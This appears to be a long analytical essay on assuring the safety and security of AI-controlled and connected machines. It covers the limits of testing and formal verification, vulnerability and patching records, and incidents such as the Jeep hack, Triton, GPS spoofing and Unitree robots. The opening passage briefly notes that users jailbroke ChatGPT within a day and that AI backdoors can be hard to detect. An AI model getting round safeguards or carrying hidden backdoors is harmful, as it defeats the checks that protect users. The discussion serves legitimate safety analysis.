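They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. Even a million safe miles by a self-driving car could stop being good evidence if other drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive. These arguments are sound, and VillainNet supports the one about backdoors. But they only establish that testing has limits,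 not that the alternative is feasible.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that formal verification cannot, at least in the near term, guarantee that an AI system is safe in the physical world, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and nobody can model the physical world accurately enough. He points to the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to check the landing software but not the landing itself. By the figures he cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

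Self-driving cars are the main test case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A proof that a car would not crash would be worth a fortune, and companies have spent heavily on the problem, but no car comes with one. The paper adds that even a correct proof describes a design, so somebody would have to keep inspecting the car to check that it still matched the design. It is similarly sceptical about modelling biology, though it favours using AI to write verified software.

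Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about complexity. Like Murray and van Oorschot, they reply that every method rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. For human behaviour, it can list everything a person might do without predicting which they will choose, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. A car could assume that a pedestrian may step in any direction at up to a certain speed. This makes the proof more trustworthy, but the car would drive more cautiously and might never move on a crowded street.

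Dickson also treats the proposal as a promise of certainty, which is not quite fair, because Dalrymple and colleagues accept a bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee. A reader's comment on Dickson's article similarly complains that he criticises bolder claims by other researchers and assumes this proposal makes the same claims.

But a probability bound depends on an accurate estimate of how often the model is wrong. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a system that is provably safe in the model over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a drone's controller takes ten steps a second and ε is one in a million, an hour's flight has 36,000 steps, and the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 96.5 per cent. Guaranteeing one failure in a billion hours would need an ε of about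 one in 36 trillion, which is too small to confirm by testing. Attackers make such a guarantee even harder to achieve because they look for situations in which the model is wrong.

Dickson is therefore probably right to doubt a general guarantee that a drone will never hurt anyone. He accepts that proofs about simplified models can make vehicles safer. The case for such proofs is strongest where the danger depends on a few quantities that reliable sensors can measure, such as distance and speed. The drone's choice of landing place depends instead on recognising people. Dalrymple and colleagues would allow a specification to use learned models for concepts like "person". Engineers might then prove that the drone never lands within five metres of anything its model labels a person, but the drone could still land on a child the model had misclassified.

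## Records of vulnerabilities and patches in deployed systems

The flaw-search model assumed that designers could remove most of a system's flaws and that searching would gradually use up the rest. Records of software in everyday use provide a test of both assumptions and some idea of how long a repair takes to reach a car or a factory. But they include only flaws that somebody found and reported, so they are harder to interpret than they look.

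### Android's change of language

Around 2019, Android's developers began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities reported each year fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Google (2022). The number rose slightly in 2023, but Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

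The number of memory errors in Android fell along with their share of all vulnerabilities, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. If Google's counts and percentages cover the same reports, total vulnerabilities fell from roughly 290 in 2019 to 150 in 2024, while flaws other than memory errors rose from about 70 to about 110. The new languages seem to have reduced only memory errors, which they were meant to prevent.

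Google cautioned in 2022 that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation. Its engineers were also fuzzing the old code and adding other protections during those years. Comparing flaws per line of code gives more direct evidence. Vander Stoep's team has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines.

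Those numbers differ by a factor of 5,000, but Vander Stoep claims only "more than 1000x". The caution is sensible, because a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. By reasoning similar to the rule of three, one event is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per million lines, at 95 per cent confidence. People have also had many more years to find flaws in the C code. But even if the Rust code has ten times as many flaws as have been found so far, it would still have 500 times fewer per line than the C code.

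The one flaw was a buffer overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, in code that switches off some of Rust's checks. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code does this. The team fixed the flaw before release. Attackers could not have used it on most phones anyway, because Android's standard memory allocator surrounds large blocks with memory pages that no program may touch, so an overflow into those pages crashes the program instead of silently changing its data.

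Rust changes also needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes of similar size. The team withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but nobody assigned the languages at random, and the easier projects may have gone to Rust. A manufacturer that has to revalidate a machine after every change would gain most from having to withdraw fewer changes.

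### Why old code matters less than expected

Android still contains more unsafe code than safe code, so one might expect memory errors to remain common for decades. Google explains the rapid decline by the age of the code. If vulnerabilities last λ years on average before someone finds and fixes them, and the rate is constant, the share left after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

In Android and the Chromium browser, new code has 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code, which corresponds to a λ of 2.5 years. Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) measured longer vulnerability lifetimes across a range of open-source programs, which give a factor of 3.4 and a λ of about four years.

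If the delivery drone's makers stopped adding memory errors today, and such errors had an average lifetime (λ) of 2.5 years, only 14 per cent of the existing ones would remain after five years, even if nobody rewrote any old code. Most of the effort in a complete rewrite would go into the code with the fewest remaining flaws. Google simulated a growing program that switches to memory-safe languages over ten years, and found that memory errors fell sharply even though there was more unsafe code at the end than at the start.

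However, flaws in old code disappear only if somebody finds each one, writes a patch and installs it. Google's inexpensive way of designing flaws out therefore depends on continued searching and patching in the old code, as well as a steady supply of new code. An industrial controller that runs the same program for 15 years gets neither benefit, because its owner installs few patches and no safer code.

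### Does searching use flaws up?

Long before Android changed languages, security researchers were debating whether searching for flaws uses them up. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, used a US government database to measure how often people discovered flaws in particular releases of several operating systems. If flaws were being used up, discoveries in a given release should have slowed as it aged. He found little sign of a slowdown and could not rule out a constant rate.

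Rescorla concluded that much of the effort people put into finding flaws may be wasted if the supply of flaws hardly shrinks. Publishing a flaw helps attackers against everyone who has not yet patched it, and a barely smaller supply offers little benefit to offset that harm.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) reached a different result in *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They traced 140 reported vulnerabilities through the code's history to find when each had entered. This let them separate flaws present at the start of the study from those introduced by later changes, which can hide any depletion of the older ones. Over seven and a half years and 15 versions, reports of the original flaws declined, with strong statistical support. The decline was slow, and the original flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6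 years.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A decline this slow would be easy to miss in noisy data, so failing to detect one doesn't show that there was none. Google's figures also fit the OpenBSD result fairly well, because average lifetimes of 2.5 and 4 years mean that half the flaws are gone after about 1.7 and 2.8 years.

But none of these records includes the number of hours spent searching. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, each of which takes a million hours on average to find. Testers who search for 100,000 hours in the first year and 50,000 in the second will find about 95 flaws and then 44. Reports fall by more than half, even though over 90 per cent of the flaws were still there when the second year began. An increase in searching could also hide a real decline in the number of flaws. The same problem affects Google's comparison of old and new code if people look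 mostly at recent changes.

*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026), from Télécom SudParis, counts the known flaws in systems that carmakers use. It lists 1,203 in Automotive Grade Linux, 56 in the tested version of QNX Neutrino, which has a respected security certification, and eight in Eclipse S-CORE, a smaller system designed for safety. Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026) attributes the gap between Automotive Grade Linux and S-CORE partly to the amount of software in each system and partly to the number of people examining it.

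How far searching depletes flaws also seems to depend on the search method, since newer AI tools found many flaws in curl that years of fuzzing had missed. A fall in reports may mean only that current tools have found most of what they can. The OpenBSD study and Google's data are good evidence that searching reduces the number of flaws in code that people maintain but seldom change, but they do not show that the remaining flaws will be hard for the next tool to find.

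### Flaws outside the car

Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, searched the US National Vulnerability Database for car-related entries from 2018 to September 2024. They found 1,663 and sorted them by the part of the system affected. The totals below are sums of their yearly counts.

| Where the flaw was | 2018–2021 | 2022–September 2024 |
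|---|---|---|
| Chips and embedded software | 903 (80%) | 118 (22%) |
| External applications, such as charging, parking and fleet management | 64 (6%) | 168 (32%) |
| Software that manufacturers use to develop and maintain cars | 58 (5%) | 97 (18%) |
| Other parts, including engine and brake computers, sensors and entertainment systems | 105 (9%) | 147 (28%) |

The kinds of mistake also changed. Buffer overflows and similar memory errors were most common in 2019 and then declined. SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two mistakes typical of websites, together rose from three in 2019 to 46 in 2023. SQL injection lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in another user's browser.

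Basu and Staron attribute the 2019 peak in chip flaws to a large number of reports about Qualcomm's chips. They found entries by searching the descriptions for car-related words, so a change in how one chipmaker describes its flaws could account for much of the later fall, which therefore doesn't show that car chips have become nearly free of flaws. If chips are left out, the share of external applications rises from 28 to 41 per cent, a much smaller change than the one in the table. Still, reports about these applications rose from about 16 a year to 61, which the chip data cannot explain.

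Basu, Staron and three colleagues then examined 413 vulnerabilities from January 2022 to September 2024 in more detail. External applications, a category that includes mobile apps, websites and cloud services, were the largest group at 36.2 per cent, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*. This was nearly three times the share in research covering 2010 to 2019. The share also rose when the team applied the earlier study's method to the new records, according to TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir*, which suggests that differences in classification alone don't explain the increase. The largest group of flaws arose when the code was written, and the next largest when it was designed.

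*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) reports 321 vulnerabilities outside the vehicle, 49.5 per cent of its total. About three-quarters of these were in cloud platforms. Some phone apps tied their commands to a car only by its identification number, which anyone can read through the windscreen of most cars. This left the apps open to replay attacks.

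The evidence is less consistent on whether the flaws are getting worse. In the study of 413 flaws, nearly 45 per cent were rated high in severity and another 16 per cent critical, compared with 5 per cent critical in an earlier study, according to New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*. OODA Loop's *Car Cybersecurity Study Shows Drop in Critical Vulnerabilities Over Past Decade* (2023) reports that the critical share fell from 25 per cent in 2016 to 12 per cent in 2022. Basu and Staron's average severity score also fell, from 8.08 out of 10 in 2019 to 7.19 in 2024. These studies used different samples, so they cannot establish whether severity is rising or falling overall.

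Severity scores are a rough guide to danger. Researchers at Télécom SudParis tried one attack on three car systems and could shut down a service on Tesla's and Red Hat's software, but not on Android Automotive. They think the attack failed there because Android changes the network port that the service uses. They ran all three systems in software containers on a laboratory computer, without the hardware protections of a real car.

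The move to the cloud helps defenders because a carmaker can repair its own server once without touching any cars. But a flaw in a server that sends commands to cars can give an attacker access to all of them at once. Basu recommends separating driving systems from entertainment systems and outside connections so that a break-in does not spread. This protects the brakes from a compromised music player, but it does less against false commands from the carmaker's own server, which arrive through a permitted channel, and it cannot protect data stored outside the car. In December 2024, researchers revealed that location data for about 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles had been accessible online.

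The team also scanned 20 open-source projects used in cars or to develop them and found 827 vulnerable libraries (pieces of ready-made code). Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* stresses that neither this number nor the 413 is a count of hacked cars. A car that uses one of these projects may contain a different version of the library or never run the faulty part.

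### Getting a patch to the machine

Many owners of industrial control systems are slow to patch them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) tracked more than 100,000 internet-accessible industrial devices in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*. Fewer than 30 per cent were patched within 60 days of a vulnerability's disclosure. If owners kept patching 30 per cent of the remaining devices every 60 days, about half would still be vulnerable after four months and 11 per cent after a year. The real proportions are probably higher, since some owners never update. Devices exposed to the internet may have less careful owners than average, but they are also the ones that most need the patch.

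A patch for a car often passes through several companies before it reaches the driver. If the flaw is in a chip's software, the carmaker cannot install a patch until the chip's supplier has written it. Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025), in *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, traced 180 flaws in the software of automotive chips to 16 root causes in 56 software modules, and found that patches for some critical modules took especially long.

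Many cars never get a repair that requires a visit to a garage. In the United States, owners have typically brought in between two-thirds and three-quarters of recalled vehicles. At that rate, a recall the size of Fiat Chrysler's after the Jeep hack, 1.4 million cars, would leave 350,000 to 470,000 unrepaired.

Over-the-air updates, which a car receives through its own radio connection, remove the need for a service visit. They must still be tested first, and they can still depend on the owner, since Basu advises drivers to install updates promptly. The update system also becomes a valuable target, because anyone who can send a false update can change the software in every car that accepts it. Over-the-air updates also can't reach vehicles that have no communications. Mills and colleagues argue that software needing fewer updates would let army vehicles operate longer in those conditions.

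Attackers often exploit vulnerabilities before defenders patch them. Of the vulnerabilities known to be exploited that the security company VulnCheck counted for 2025, about three in ten were under attack on or before the day they were published, so even an immediate patch would have come too late for some victims. AI models that can turn a published patch into a working attack will probably leave less time to patch the rest.

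That figure covers only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never known to be exploited. Between January 2022 and September 2024, only 17 car-related vulnerabilities were in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Most of the 413 vulnerabilities in the study did not appear in any of the exploitation records the team checked. Car owners therefore seem to face much less danger from a late patch than companies with vulnerable office networks do. But investigators look for intrusions in office networks far more often than in cars, so some attacks on cars may have gone unnoticed.

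### Flaws that are missing features

Faster patching helps only if a patch can correct the flaw. In 2022, the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a collection of 56 vulnerabilities in industrial equipment from ten manufacturers. Many came from the design of the devices rather than from mistakes in the code. The devices accepted engineering commands without checking who sent them, protected passwords with weak cryptography, or installed new firmware (the software built into a device) without checking its source. Forescout calls such equipment "insecure by design".

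If a controller opens a valve for anyone who sends the right message, the manufacturer can add authentication only by changing the message format and giving each controller a way to store keys. The plant's engineering computers and any other manufacturer's devices that send the same messages must change too. If the plant updates only the controller, its engineers can no longer operate the valve. If the controller still accepts old messages during the changeover, an attacker can still use them to open the valve. Some older controllers may also lack the memory or computing power for cryptography.

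The plant's owner will usually do better to put the controller on a separate network and restrict which computers can reach it. This isolation is added years after the design, and it fails if an attacker takes over one of the permitted computers.

Forescout found that 74 per cent of the affected product families had some kind of security certification, and that flaws of this type often had no entry in the CVE register because manufacturers and researchers regarded them as known properties of the product. Forescout sells tools for monitoring industrial networks, so it benefits from attention to flaws that owners cannot patch, but anyone can check the devices' documentation to confirm that the features are missing. If the register leaves out many of these flaws, coding errors will look like a larger part of the problem than they are, and methods that prevent coding errors will look more effective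 than they are.

### The basis of DARPA's 80 to 90 per cent

This affects DARPA's estimate that formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 per cent of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities. DARPA paid for many of the formal methods tools, and Mills and colleagues repeat its estimate without explanation.

DARPA's estimate of 80 per cent or more may be based on its *Resilient Software Systems Colloquium convenes 300+ leaders* (2025), which attributes nearly 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CVE to parsers and similar components. A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming data, such as a message or an image file, and works out its structure. DARPA has developed tools that generate secure parsers automatically. If parsers cause 80 per cent of flaws and these tools make parsers safe, the estimate would follow. DARPA does not draw this connection, so it may have arrived at the number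 in another way.

The argument would still have weak points. CVE covers mostly commercial and open-source software, and nobody has shown that military equipment has the same mixture of flaws. CVE also leaves out many flaws that come from missing security features, like those in OT:ICEFALL, as well as leaked passwords and valid but harmful commands, which even a perfect parser would pass on.

Android is a rough comparison, although its developers used safer programming languages rather than proofs. Memory errors made up about three-quarters of its vulnerabilities in 2019. By 2024, Google had removed most of them, and the total number of vulnerabilities had fallen by about half. Google had full control of its own code, whereas armed forces buy software from many contractors and keep it for decades, so they would probably need longer.

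A reduction of 80 to 90 per cent would be valuable if DARPA achieved it. In the earlier example of a drone with 1,000 flaws, it would lower the attacker's chance of finding an unpatched one from 80 per cent to between 15 and 28 per cent. That calculation assumes the remaining flaws are no easier to find than the ones removed. This seems unlikely to hold for missing authentication, because an attacker can learn from a controller's manual that it accepts anyone's commands.

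## Incidents that test the claims of each side

The radio in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee accepted commands from unauthorized people. Unlike counts of reported flaws, individual cases can show how such a mistake got into a product, who noticed it and how long owners waited for a repair. The Jeep case tests isolation, and the other cases test separate safety controllers, patching, and the expectation that new industries will avoid old mistakes.

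### The Jeep Cherokee and isolation

In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe how they took over a Jeep's radio through the mobile phone network and then interfered with the car's steering and brakes. They chose the Jeep after comparing the designs of many vehicles, because it had many ways in, a simple internal network and features such as automatic parking, which let a computer turn the wheel. The radio was connected to both of the networks that link the car's computers, including the one for steering and brakes. After breaking into the radio, the researchers needed further work before they could send messages on those networks.

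Testers had already found the vulnerability used in the hack. According to the chronology that the manufacturer, FCA US (2015), gave the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, an outside company discovered in January 2014 that the radio had a communications port open by mistake. The radio's supplier started work on improvements at once, but owners of older cars got no update until 16 July 2015, five days before *Wired* magazine published an account of the hack.

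| Repair | Who had to act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Close the port in newly built cars | The manufacturer and its supplier | July 2014 |
| Update the radios in cars already sold | Each owner or a dealer | From July 2015, over about two years |
| Block the port on the phone network | The phone company, Sprint | 23 July 2015, after a trial in one market |
| Put a gateway between the radio and the controls | The manufacturer, in new cars only | Most vehicles from model year 2018 |

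Sprint's block protected every car at once because owners didn't have to do anything. According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), attacks were then possible only from within about 30 metres, and only on the roughly 3 per cent of cars whose owners paid for a mobile hotspot. FCA US also recalled 1.4 million vehicles and posted the owners a USB drive with the update. Its *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 38 per cent of them as remedied by October 2015, 80 per cent by the following July and almost 99 per cent by July 2017. That left about 19,000 vehicles, far fewer than a typical recall would, although the remedied total includes vehicles that were inspected and found to need no repair.

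FCA never accepted that the flaw was a legal defect, and pointed out that exploiting it had required physical access to a vehicle. The researchers did need a Jeep to study, but once they had developed the attack, they could use it on other people's cars without touching them.

The best evidence for isolation comes from cars that the Jeep attack did not affect. Harman, which made the Jeep's radio, also supplied radios to Volkswagen, Audi and Bentley. Hackett (2016) reports in *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi* that NHTSA investigated for five months and found no reason to suspect the same vulnerabilities in those radios. Audi and Bentley had divided the radio's communications into separate compartments, and their radios also interacted differently with the rest of the car. These cars are the closest thing to a control group in any of these cases, but NHTSA relied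 on technical information from the companies, so its finding doesn't show how those cars would have held up against a determined red team.

The update closed the remote route into the Jeep but did not redesign its internal network. In 2016, SecurityWeek reported that Miller and Valasek had found new attacks on the same car, using physical access to inject messages into that network. FCA later redesigned the connection between the radio and the control networks by adding a security gateway. FCA US's *Security Gateway Module FAQ* (2024) says that most of its vehicles have had one since model year 2018. According to a service document published by NHTSA, the gateway leaves no direct wire between the radio and the control networks, and authenticates both the sender and the command before passing on a request.

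The gateway itself needed a repair. FCA US's *SGW Module Software Update* (2020) covered about 8,467 Jeep Renegades whose gateways might not have been in the more secure mode meant for customers.

### Triton and separate safety controllers

In 2017, attackers tried to reprogram controllers in the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This system is supposed to work even when the main control system has failed. The security company Dragos discovered the malware, known as Triton or Trisis, in November. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that the malware could replace the logic in Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. A controller with altered logic might not respond to rising pressure.

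Schneider had built a physical safeguard into these controllers. CyberArk's *Anatomy of the Triton Malware Attack* describes a key switch on the front panel that must be in the "program" position before the controller accepts new software. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that at this plant the key was in that position during the attack and the safety system was connected to the operations network. Both went against recommended practice.

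Security companies disagree about whether the Triton attack used a vulnerability. Dragos says that the malware exploited "no inherent vulnerability" in Schneider's products, while Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* says that it exploited vulnerabilities in the safety system. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the system. A controller that accepts new logic when its key is turned is working as designed, but the plant as a whole, with the key turned and the network connected, let an attacker threaten its most important safety requirement.

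The attack failed, and OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, records that the safety system shut the plant down safely. An unplanned shutdown is expensive, but designers of such systems prefer it to other failures. The case is evidence against assuming that a safety controller will stay separate, and some evidence for designing it to stop the plant when something goes wrong.

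Schneider told customers to keep the key out of the program position except when configuring a controller, and to isolate the safety network from the rest of the plant. Each owner had to do this separately, so the weakness was not fixed everywhere at once. Turning the key takes seconds, but engineers have to remember to do it after every maintenance job for decades. A switch that returned to the running position by itself would be a better design because it would not rely on their memory.

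Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* warns that attackers could do the same to any process safety system. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* gives less cause for alarm about the attack spreading, because the attackers must have studied this particular controller closely and built the malware to fit it. Both points seem right. Anyone with enough access can probably reprogram a programmable controller, but each model takes new work. A relief valve can't be attacked this way because it has no logic to replace.

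### Satellite navigation and patching

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Designers of the older systems published the format of the civil signals so that anyone could build a receiver, but they did not include any proof of where a signal came from. Someone with a transmitter on the ground can therefore imitate the satellites and give an aircraft or ship a false position, although it is easier to jam the signals, which only blocks them. A patch can change the receiver's software, but it cannot add a digital signature to the signals the receiver picks up.

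Engineers have known about this weakness for decades, but it has recently become a routine problem for airlines. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded a provisional 57.1 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 28.1 in 2021. Between 2023 and 2025, this rate rose by 43 per cent. Over the same two years, reports of jamming rose by 67 per cent and reports of spoofing by 193 per cent, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). Signal losses and reports measure different things, since a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal, but some of the faster growth in reports may only reflect crews becoming more used to reporting.

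One remedy is to authenticate the signal, which Europe's Galileo system can now do. The satellite sends a short code calculated from its message and a secret key, and publishes the key a little later. A receiver stores the code and checks it when the key arrives. To forge a message, an attacker would need the key before the satellite publishes it, because the receiver doesn't accept codes made with that key afterwards.

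Authentication protects the content of a satellite's message but not its arrival time. An attacker could record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it, and a delay of one millionth of a second makes the satellite seem 300 metres further away. Authentication also does not prevent jamming, and it only helps aircraft and ships whose receivers can check the codes. Many will need new equipment, which on aircraft must also be certified.

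The other remedy is backup navigation. An inertial system uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track movement from the last known position. It receives no radio signals, so a false transmitter cannot mislead it directly. However, its small errors accumulate, and after an hour an airliner's estimated position may be off by a kilometre or more. Aircraft can also measure their distance from radio beacons on the ground, though not in mid-ocean. Ships near a coast can compare their satellite position with radar and with what the crew can see. RTÉ lists such cross-checks as a defence, along with receivers that use several satellite systems. These receivers are less useful against spoofing, because one attacker may be able to imitate all the systems.

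Regulators are still mainly helping crews cope with interference. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first bulletin on the problem in March 2022 and its fourth revision in July 2026. EASA (2026) highlights standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference, which are useful but do not strengthen the signal.

So far, these measures seem to contain most of the danger. IATA reports that the overall accident rate fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, even though GPS losses did not fall. Accidents are too rare for this to show that interference is harmless, and the RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) says that people have already died because of it. An airliner also has two pilots and several other ways to navigate, all of which a delivery drone that steers by satellite alone would lack.

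### Unitree and the mistakes of a new industry

The Chinese company Unitree began selling humanoid robots years after the Jeep recall and so had time to learn from it. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published flaws that let an attacker take complete control of several of the company's robots. Particle News' *Researchers Expose UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections* lists two humanoid models and two four-legged ones. An attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, but an infected robot could then infect others near it.

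The flaws were in the function that connects a new robot to its owner's WiFi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Unitree had built the encryption keys into the robots' software and that Makris had published them in July. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* adds that an attacker could easily bypass the authentication and that the robot did not properly check the text it received, so it could execute part of that text as a command.

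Each of these mistakes had already been seen in other products. The last is related to SQL injection, which has affected websites for decades. A memory-safe language would not have prevented any of them, but a separate key for each robot would at least have stopped one published key from working on all the others.

Unitree had an earlier warning in April 2025, when Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that anyone who found a certain web service could see the locations of the company's Go1 robot dogs and watch their camera feeds without logging in. If the owner had not changed the default password, an attacker could also control the dog.

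The September flaws were still in the robots' software on the 20th, about two months after the keys became public. Unitree acknowledged them on the 29th, said most of the fixes were complete and promised updates soon. Another flaw followed in February 2026, in how the company protects its firmware files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) says the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products, although nobody had published a way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge.

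The Unitree case is good evidence that one leading manufacturer repeated old mistakes, but weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. The researchers chose a popular brand, and Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) describes the case as one of the first of its kind. Other makers' robots may be more secure, or may have had less attention.

### Polish power plants and an unwritten requirement

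On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, computer attacks hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national team that investigates such attacks, compares these to arson because their only purpose was destruction. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attacks disrupted communications but did not interrupt the supply of electricity or heat.

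The attackers got in mostly through poor configuration. According to SecurityWeek, the targeted sites had firewalls exposed to the internet, with default credentials and no second login step. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* relays the US government's advice to change default passwords at once and to require suppliers to enforce this. An operator can change a password in minutes without a patch, and a manufacturer can design out default passwords by shipping every device with its own.

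In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heat and power plant, after an investigation of more than three months. The investigators found a previously unobserved route through a private mobile network. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the router that connected one wind farm to such a network. The router met all the grid operator's requirements and no longer had its default password. But no requirement covered its administrative interface, and the installers had connected it to a part of the site's network that the compromised firewall managed.

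A proof that the router met its requirements would have succeeded without revealing the problem. A tester who attacked the wind farm from a compromised firewall might well have found it. The HACMS red team similarly learned more about isolation by starting inside the helicopter's camera software.

### The limits of case reports

All of these cases became public because something failed or because researchers made it fail. When a design stops an attack, there is usually nothing to report. Audi's compartments are on record only because NHTSA investigated other customers of the same supplier. Case reports therefore make design look worse than it is. They may also make testing look worse, since flaws that testers find and repair before a product goes on sale are rarely reported.

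Failures often go unreported. Pilots reported only 2.6 to 8.1 per cent of the interference detected from December 2025 to May 2026, according to workshop figures from ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency. The RNT Foundation quotes an estimate that spoofing is 50 times more common than reports suggest. EASA counted about 6,000 incidents in 2025, so by that estimate the true number might be nearer 300,000.

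Publicity can also produce false reports of attacks. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) examined 30 reports from the Jeep recall in which owners suspected hacking. Owners submitted 26 of them after the magazine article, mostly about features such as the radio or air conditioning, and NHTSA could not confirm any.

Such cases also cannot show how often a safeguard stops an attack. Cisco says that more than 15,000 sites use Triconex controllers, and only one is known to have been Triton's target. The public record would be the same whether the attackers tried only that plant or tried 50 and gave up at 49 because the key was in the running position. The key switch would have stopped none of the attacks in the first case and 98 per cent in the second.

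## What regulators require and what practitioners report

Researchers got into the Jeep's radio through a communications port that someone had left open by mistake. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rule on vehicle security, now lists "superfluous internet ports left open" among the threats that carmakers in Europe and many other countries must consider before selling a car. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates.

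The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, and section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices. IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems, is voluntary unless a contract or law mandates it. All three require both secure design and continuing defence.

| Rule | Before sale | Afterwards | For how long | Penalty |
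|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Risk assessment, protections and tests for each type of vehicle | Monitoring, response to threats, a yearly report | Until the last vehicle of the type is off the road | Loss of approval |
| UN Regulation 156 | An audited system for managing updates | Controlled, traceable updates | Certificate lasts three years | Loss of approval |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, with no known exploitable flaws | Regular tests, free security updates, reports of attacks | At least five years, or the product's expected life if shorter | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
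| Section 524B | A plan for handling flaws and a list of software components | Routine and urgent patches | No fixed number of years | Refusal of the application; court action for later failures |
| IEC 62443 | A secure development process and suitable security functions | Patching and maintenance by the plant's owner | No fixed number of years | None of its own |

### Approval for cars

Under Regulation 155, an approval authority checks the carmaker's documents and then tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the carmaker rated as high. This saves effort, but the official tests are likely to be weakest for dangers the carmaker overlooked. In the Carnegie Mellon wargame, designers using a systematic method missed just over half of the attacks. The regulation's list of threats reduces the risk of such gaps, because the authority must refuse approval if the carmaker ignored anything on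 it. The list includes false satellite signals, stolen keys for software updates and attacks through the carmaker's own servers.

After approval, the carmaker must keep monitoring its cars, including those already on the road, and deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe". The regulation does not define that phrase, so a carmaker that took a year to release a patch could argue that it had complied.

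A carmaker can't sell a model that has lost its approval, which is a severe penalty for a model in production but matters much less for one the company has stopped making. A carmaker that neglects its old cars could also lose the certificate it needs for new ones, which gives it a reason to keep supporting them, but a bankrupt company has no such reason. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a request for UN guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, with Regulation 155 as one example.

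Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, groups the UN regulations with ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle security, and describes such security work as a condition of selling cars. But the standard appears in the regulation only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's experts should know. Following the standard is not a legal duty, though it is a convenient way to produce the evidence the regulation requires.

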